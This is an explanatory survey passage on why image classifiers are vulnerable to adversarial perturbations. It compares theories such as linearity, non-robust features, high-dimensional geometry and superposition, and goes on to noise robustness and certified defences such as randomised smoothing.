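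*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) changes the training reward for vision-language models. A model loses reward if it states more confidence in a wrong answer than in a correct answer to the same question, or as much confidence on a corrupted picture as on the clean one. The required drop in confidence grows with the severity of the corruption. The comparison of clean and corrupted pictures lowered calibration error and left accuracy largely unchanged, but training and testing used the same eight corruption types, so the result may not hold for others.

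## Why can such small changes alter the answer?

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples but have not agreed on one. The five with the most recent evidence are based on the near-linear response of networks, patterns in the data that people ignore, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the way networks store features, and the size of the region a network assigns to each class.

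### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks fail because they behave too linearly. An earlier guess was that they fail because they are extremely non-linear. As in the linear example of the fast gradient sign method, many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score, and for a given ε the total grows with the number of input values, n.

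Deep networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, such as ReLUs, because such parts are easier to train. The main evidence that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable to small changes is that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as a linear function of the image, fools most networks in a single step. Classifiers without hidden layers are just as easy to fool, and extreme non-linearity could not explain their vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues also report that some strongly non-linear models, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, resist the attacks better.

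Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity does not explain why PGD, which takes many small steps, succeeds so much more often than a single step. A deep network's slopes do change over short distances, but the network can still be linear enough for one step to cause an error.

The dependence on n is a weaker point, because the score of the clean image is also a sum over n values and can grow as fast as the attacker's effect. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block and giving each copy a quarter of the original weight leaves a linear classifier's scores unchanged, and an attacker still needs the same change per value. A large input therefore does not by itself make a linear classifier fragile. The classifier is fragile if its weights are large compared with the scores it gives to real images, and linearity does not explain why training would produce such weights.

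### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace these weights to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

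$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but a small change to the image can make it predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for relying on such features.

In an invented example, a classifier tells cats from dogs using two features, both positive on average for cats and negative for dogs. The first averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its sign gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. The second averages only 0.05 and −0.05, but its standard deviation is 0.0125, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance,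 which gives weights of 8 and 320. A typical cat scores 8 × 0.5 + 320 × 0.05 = 20. An attacker who lowers both features by 0.1 reduces that score by 32.8 to −12.8, and the classifier's output changes to "dog". A classifier that used only the first feature would be slightly less accurate, but its score would fall only from 4 to 3.2.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

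1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, for instance).
3. They computed a small perturbation that made the classifier give the target class.
4. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

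They repeated the procedure on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Relabelling by a fixed rule gives stronger evidence than relabelling with random targets. A network that had learned what the relabelled dogs look like would misclassify every clean dog as a cat. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. Gabriel Goh found that, with random targets, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that the perturbation had changed slightly.

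Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and are useless for training a new one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns should be called features. They built one dataset from the features of an ordinary classifier and another from those of an adversarially trained one. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that need none: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which teaches it to remove noise. They then put a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy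 the same method reached on natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With labels alone, the corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues were close, at 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. This narrows the meaning of "feature" but does not invalidate the relabelling experiment, which concerned classifiers trained with labels.

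Li and colleagues' second criticism is more serious. Ilyas and colleagues had also made a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a robust classifier. They took this as evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. With contrastive learning, robust accuracy was as low as 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this method, therefore does not produce a robust network.

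### Errors near every point in high dimensions

Nobody knows the probability distribution of natural photographs, which makes theorems about them hard to prove. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) therefore introduces a task with a known distribution. The network is given a point in 500 dimensions and must tell which of two concentric spheres it lies on, one of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3.

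A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a form of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions.

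Their theorem connects the error rate to this distance. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed number exceeds with probability μ. The bound holds for every network because it depends only on the geometry of the sphere. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 0.045. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. A cap that covers 1% of the surface starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so it is only about 0.1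 away from a typical point.

Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the maximum distance only to 0.21. At a 1% error rate in 150,528 dimensions, the size of an ImageNet input, the maximum would be 0.006. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres, and where they could measure an error rate, the distances were close to the maximum for that rate.

The theorem allows a network to have no adversarial examples if it makes no errors. One of the three designs can produce only ellipsoidal boundaries, and with unlimited training data it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on one million points instead, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. These errors in length cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can move along the axes where they are largest.

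Other theorems cover more than spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a similar result for any imperfect classifier, provided that the data are spread out in a suitable way. Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for errors on clean inputs. They showed that for a class to which a classifier assigns less than half of the space of possible images, the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, or that lie within an l2 distance ε of a different answer, is at least

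$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the highest probability density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U equals 1 and the share is at least 99.3% for ε = 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 1 is a change of only about 4.6 brightness steps per value.

Natural images are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around the images of each class in three datasets. They aligned each box with the directions in which the images vary most and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The value at 32 by 32 implies that U is at least about 10¹⁰⁶⁷, so the formula gives a number far below zero and guarantees nothing. Pal and colleagues had already proved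 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

The volumes are rough estimates. Each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 flipped, cropped and filtered versions per class. But λ is more than a thousand times the value at which the formula would start to guarantee anything, so better estimates would probably not produce a guarantee.

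Yet attacks become easier as images get larger. In the same study, the researchers trained 192 networks on the same photographs at four resolutions and measured the change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 brightness steps at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.2 at 400 by 400. The l2 length of the whole change rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, because the smaller changes were spread over 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from geometry combined with the data or from the design of the networks.

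### More features than dimensions

Each hidden layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers. Researchers often treat a concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of such lists, and call that direction a feature. In a space of 20 dimensions, where each list has 20 numbers, at most 20 directions can all be at right angles to one another. If any one image contains few of the features, a network can store many more than 20 by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

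Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and an attacker can raise each of the 51 by 0.05. The network's reading of that feature then rises by 0.05 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.30, six times the true rise. Small changes add up as they do in the linear explanation, but here the sum is over features inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features are easier to pack together. Models that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training made the models store fewer features, and interference was about twice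 as high in the models without it.

The evidence from real networks is indirect, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately when the networks had been adversarially trained, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 dictionary entries on average and PGD images activated 351. Images made with the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, but that method also causes many errors, so activating many extra entries cannot be the only way an attack works.

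*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose correct answer can be recomputed after any change to the input. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. When the network's middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded. The perturbations predicted from the overlaps between class directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those that PGD found, where 1 means the same direction.

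They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. When an attack changed the prediction from truck to car, it also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Clean accuracy was also lower with two dimensions, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% with ten.

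Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, yet attacks can bring their accuracy to zero, so overlap between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause there. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has. When they strengthened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and accept that other causes may dominate elsewhere. Overlapping features in earlier layers could also matter, but the only evidence so far comes from indirect measures such as the autoencoders.

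### The size of a class's region

Salvatore and colleagues look at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including images that mean nothing to a person. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. To measure how many dimensions the samples fill, they computed the variance $\lambda_j$ along each principal direction and combined the variances into the participation ratio:

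$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class region had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network's regions. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's regions reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP's regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters were about as large.

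If the region of images that a network assigns to one class extends in almost every direction, it passes close to almost every image. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension that a flat region lacks adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. In a simplified model of CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 for a region with few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072. If the "cat" region has that many dimensions, a photograph of a dog lies very near it.

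If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and random images lay farther from the regions. Most samples looked like noise, and only the smallest regions of the most robust networks yielded a recognisable horse, dog or deer. The comparison also counts against explanations based on input size alone, since all 18 networks take inputs of the same size.

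These are correlations, and adversarial training could shrink the regions as a by-product of making the network robust. The measured dimension also depends on the starting point, because every sample begins as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples stay almost identical to the noise, so their participation ratio must be high. The dimension then mostly reflects how close the region is to noise. Salvatore and colleagues did find that distance from noise closely tracks distance from natural images, so the measure is still informative about photographs.

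### Which explanations fit together?

Linearity, non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations because they describe different parts of the same process. The data contain faint patterns that predict the label, training gives these patterns large weights, and the network's near-linear response lets small changes to many of them add up. Superposition describes how the network stores the patterns. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects non-robust features to superposition in a small model of the kind that Gorton and Lewis used, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the model discard exactly the faint features at all four levels of sparsity, which left fewer features to overlap. This result was almost guaranteed, because the faint features were about a thirtieth as strong as the others and an attack could easily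 overwhelm them.

Researchers also disagree about non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues hold that a feature is not robust or fragile in itself, because that depends on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the answer. Salvatore and colleagues think networks should overcome their reliance on non-robust features, and aim to train networks with smaller regions. Large regions may result from the other mechanisms, so their size is better seen as describing the vulnerability than as a competing cause.

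### Why do perturbations transfer between networks?

Non-robust features are the most direct explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same data learn similar patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network tends to reverse it for others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

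Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer, but that explanation works only if separately trained networks end up with similar weights. Superposition can explain this similarity. In the small models of Stevinson and colleagues, the way features occurred together in the data determined how the network arranged them. When features were unrelated, each training run produced a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred between runs. The rate was 33% when features occurred in pairs and 98% when the pattern of co-occurrence linked all the classes.

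Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. This fits the view that non-robust features depend on the training method.

People can recognize more in the part of a perturbation that networks share than in the rest. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph. People who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the photograph's correct label out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. The averaged perturbation often showed the object's outline with light and dark reversed, which lowers the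 object's contrast when added to the photograph. At a size of about five brightness steps, the averaged perturbations cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single ResNet-50 cut it to 63.3%. Some of what transfers is therefore visible structure, which the non-robust account alone would not predict.

The geometric theorems and the size of class regions do not explain transfer, because they imply that every network has errors close to most images but not that two networks share these errors.

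### Do the explanations cover blur and fog?

None of the experiments in this section used blur or fog. ResNet-50 lost about 40 points of accuracy under the blur corruptions of ImageNet-C, far more than the linear explanation would suggest. Blur and fog are not aimed at a network's weights, so their effects should partly cancel. The theorems concern errors near the kind of images a network normally receives, but a heavily blurred photograph is far from its original. Superposition and region size may also matter for corrupted images, but neither leads to a specific prediction about them.

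Non-robust features come closest to explaining why small changes alter the answer. If a network relies on faint, fine-grained patterns, blur would erase many of them and fog would weaken them by lowering contrast, even without an attacker. That would also explain why people, who rely more on large shapes, cope better. None of these studies tested this prediction. One test would be to blur the test images for a network trained only on the relabelled data.

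## Are errors in noise and adversarial errors the same weakness?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial errors are the same weakness, because both belong to the set of images the network misclassifies. Random noise samples this set, while an attack searches for the point in it nearest to the original image. If a network misclassifies even a small share of the noisy copies of a photograph, they expect some misclassified images to lie very close to the photograph. Their argument relies on a formula that is exact when the decision boundary is flat.

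### From an error rate to a distance

Take the linear score s(x) from the earlier sections, which is positive when the answer is right. The distance from a clean image $x_0$ to the boundary is $d = s(x_0)/\|w\|_2$. Gaussian noise changes the score by $\sigma\|w\|_2 Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal number. The answer is wrong when $s(x_0) + \sigma\|w\|_2 Z$ is below zero, that is, when $Z$ is below $-d/\sigma$. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. The error rate in noise is then

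$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative, so the distance is positive. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise depends on it. On CIFAR-10 that length is 5.54 at this σ, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. That distance, 0.23, is about one brightness step per value when spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values. A network with a flat boundary can therefore classify 99% of visibly grainy copies correctly and still misclassify a copy whose change nobody could see.

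Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away very slowly. The table applies the formula to σ = 0.1.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Length of CIFAR-10 noise divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 7 |

A network with a flat decision boundary would have to misclassify fewer than one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an image to have no errors within an l2 distance of 0.5, the usual limit for adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10.

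### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, up to an l2 distance of 1, and compared σ and the distance to that error with the straight line the formula predicts. The networks included ordinary ones, networks trained on noise and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were farther from the images than predicted.

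PGD can miss errors, so the measured distances are upper bounds, and the nearest error may be closer than the formula predicts. This was the case in one illustration, which shows two-dimensional slices of image space through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In the ImageNet slice, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, but a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

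In the CIFAR-10 slice, with σ = 0.04, the reported prediction for the distance to an error is 0.081, and an error was found at 0.159. The error rate printed beside the prediction, 0.21%, would give 0.115 instead. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Either prediction is within a factor of two of the distance found, while the noisy copies are about 2.2 away from the clean image.

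Another slice gives more direct evidence that errors in noise and adversarial errors come from the same weakness. At σ = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of these errors, which cancels most of their differences and keeps what they share. The network also misclassified the average, which was only 0.33 from the clean image, while each noisy copy was about 2.8 away. PGD found an error at 0.12, close to the 0.11 that the formula predicts.

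In some slices, however, the random error and the PGD error have different labels, and in one slice through two random errors the boundary does not come near the clean image. The flat boundary is a good approximation for the typical image in these networks, but this is an empirical observation and is not guaranteed to hold.

### What the isoperimetric inequality guarantees

A theorem does guarantee something similar, for a different set of images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from work by Christer Borell in 1975, concerns any error set E, whatever its shape. If noisy copies $x'$ of an image fall in E with probability μ, then

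$$\mathbb{P}\big(d(x', E) \le \varepsilon\big) \ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The left side is the share of noisy copies that lie within ε of an error. Setting the right side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5.

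The theorem resembles the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with the same area. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, is close to the fewest noisy copies. An error set of any other shape has more border, so it is close to more of the copies.

The bound applies to noisy images, not to the clean one. A hypothetical network could classify every point within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point beyond that incorrectly. At σ = 0.1 it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, because few noise vectors are longer than 5.7. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest one. Errors in noise therefore prove that most noisy images have adversarial examples close by. Drawing the same conclusion about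 clean images also requires the observation that real decision boundaries are roughly flat.

This theorem requires only the distribution of the noise, which the researcher chooses, so unlike the earlier theorems about clean error, it holds for real networks without further assumptions. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For the five networks they tested, the distances were already close to the maximum that the error rate in noise allows. These networks can hardly become more robust around noisy images unless they make fewer errors in noise. Even at σ = 0.6, an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ would not be low enough to keep errors at a distance of 5 from a typical noisy image.

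### Randomised smoothing

The link between noise and distance also has a constructive use. Randomised smoothing takes a network f and replaces it with a vote. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that f names most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Lécuyer and other researchers had already derived a guarantee for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one possible. Suppose f gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. No change shorter than

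$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

under the l2 norm can alter the answer of g. If σ is 0.5 and f calls 90% of the noisy copies a cat and 5% a dog, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If nothing is known about the runner-up except that it has at most the remaining 10%, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and gives 0.64.

In the proof for two classes, moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give the top class with probability $p_A$ before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its top class keeps a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ of the votes, which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This bound is the formula of Ford and colleagues with $\mu = 1 - p_A$. They use the flat boundary to approximate the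 network itself, but here it is the worst case for the vote, so the bound is a guarantee. The guarantee covers only g, and an attacker may still fool f on a single copy of the image.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all the copies agree, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the votes, puts the time for certifying all 50,000 validation photographs this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

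The network f must classify noisy images accurately, which ordinary networks do not. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead puts a diffusion model trained to remove noise in front of an existing classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the denoised image can still differ noticeably from the original. They search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and train the classifier on the resulting denoised images.

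Certified accuracy at a radius r is the percentage of test images that g classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. The table gives it for ImageNet.

| Radius (l2) | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 60.6 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 48.0 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 17.0 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | – | 29 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so each of their figures has a standard error of four to five points. Their group and Cohen's also chose the best σ for each radius, while the third group used one system for all radii.

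In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) aimed to remove the trade-off in the choice of σ. On CIFAR-10, an existing denoising classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1, which is beyond the limit of 3.2σ. With σ = 1, the same classifier reached 32.2% and 19.3% at those radii. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image, and proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified radius. Their system reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that adapts σ. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their system at every radius up to 1.5, and worse only at radius 2, where the fixed σ could certify nothing.

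Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take a rival approach that needs no sampling. No layer of their network changes its output by more than its input changed, so the top class's lead in score directly gives a radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. They scaled the network to 1–2 billion parameters on ImageNet and improved on earlier networks of this kind by up to 8% at radius 1.

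All these radii are small compared with the changes that the usual attacks allow. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by a third of a brightness step. An l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes of length up to 6.1, far larger than the largest radius in the table.

### Where the two kinds of robustness part

If errors in noise and adversarial errors were the same weakness, making a network robust to one should make it robust to the other. The clearest exception is the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network on several kinds of random change. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

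| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Random smooth bending | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The adversarially trained network is much more robust to attacks but much worse in noise. Since the digits are almost entirely black or white, the network seems to have learned to apply a threshold. If every value below 0.5 counted as blank, an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.3 could not turn a blank pixel into ink. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is unbounded and would push about one blank pixel in twenty over the threshold. Such a network does not have a flat boundary, so the formula does not apply to it. Natural photographs contain many intermediate values, so the same threshold would not work on them.

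Fog and reduced contrast are a second exception. At the highest severity of contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. In the heaviest fog, the ordinary network was 76.6% accurate and the adversarially trained one 44.2%. A network trained on noise with σ = 0.1 did worse than both, with 19.4% on contrast and 38.0% on fog. The formula and the isoperimetric inequality don't cover these corruptions because they describe noise that spreads equally in all directions around an image. Low contrast moves every image a long way in one direction, towards uniform grey.

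Rusak and colleagues disagree with Ford and colleagues more broadly. On ImageNet-C, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 29.1% accurate and an ordinary one 39.2%. Much of that gap comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean photographs, which was only 60.5%. Its accuracy under corruption was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. But their averages with and without the noise corruptions imply that the adversarially trained network was also less accurate on those three types, at about 17.5% compared with 27%, which would not be expected from Ford and colleagues' argument. Part of the explanation may be that Rusak and colleagues used the published JPEG files, in which compression has already altered the noise.

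They found that training on noise slightly improved adversarial robustness. Their noise-trained ResNet-50 was 28.1% accurate under an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.001, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network. That budget is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad groups, such as birds and fish, and scored each network by dividing its accuracy under a perturbation by its accuracy on clean images. Over ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and low contrast, the ordinary network and a network trained on PGD adversarial examples both averaged 0.85. A network trained on all ten perturbations averaged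 0.97, but it scored only 0.01 under a white-box PGD attack, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.00.

Although the averages are equal, the effects on individual perturbations differ widely. Training on PGD examples raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered it for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75 and for sideways shifts from 0.89 to 0.81. The results of Laugros and colleagues therefore support Ford and colleagues on noise, and "independent" describes only the average over a particular list of perturbations.

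Their second result, that training on common perturbations left the network vulnerable to attack, also fits the formula. Their attacks changed each value by one to thirteen brightness steps, while a boundary at distance 0.23 from an ImageNet photograph is about a seventh of a step per value away. Even if noise training moved the boundary several times farther away, the attack would still succeed almost every time.

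The largest comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), points to the same asymmetry. It measured both kinds of robustness in 229 models trained on seven datasets. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Still correct in uniform noise of up to 0.1 per value (%) |
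|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 61.7 |
| On uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| On PGD examples | 83.8 | 46.3 | 96.6 |

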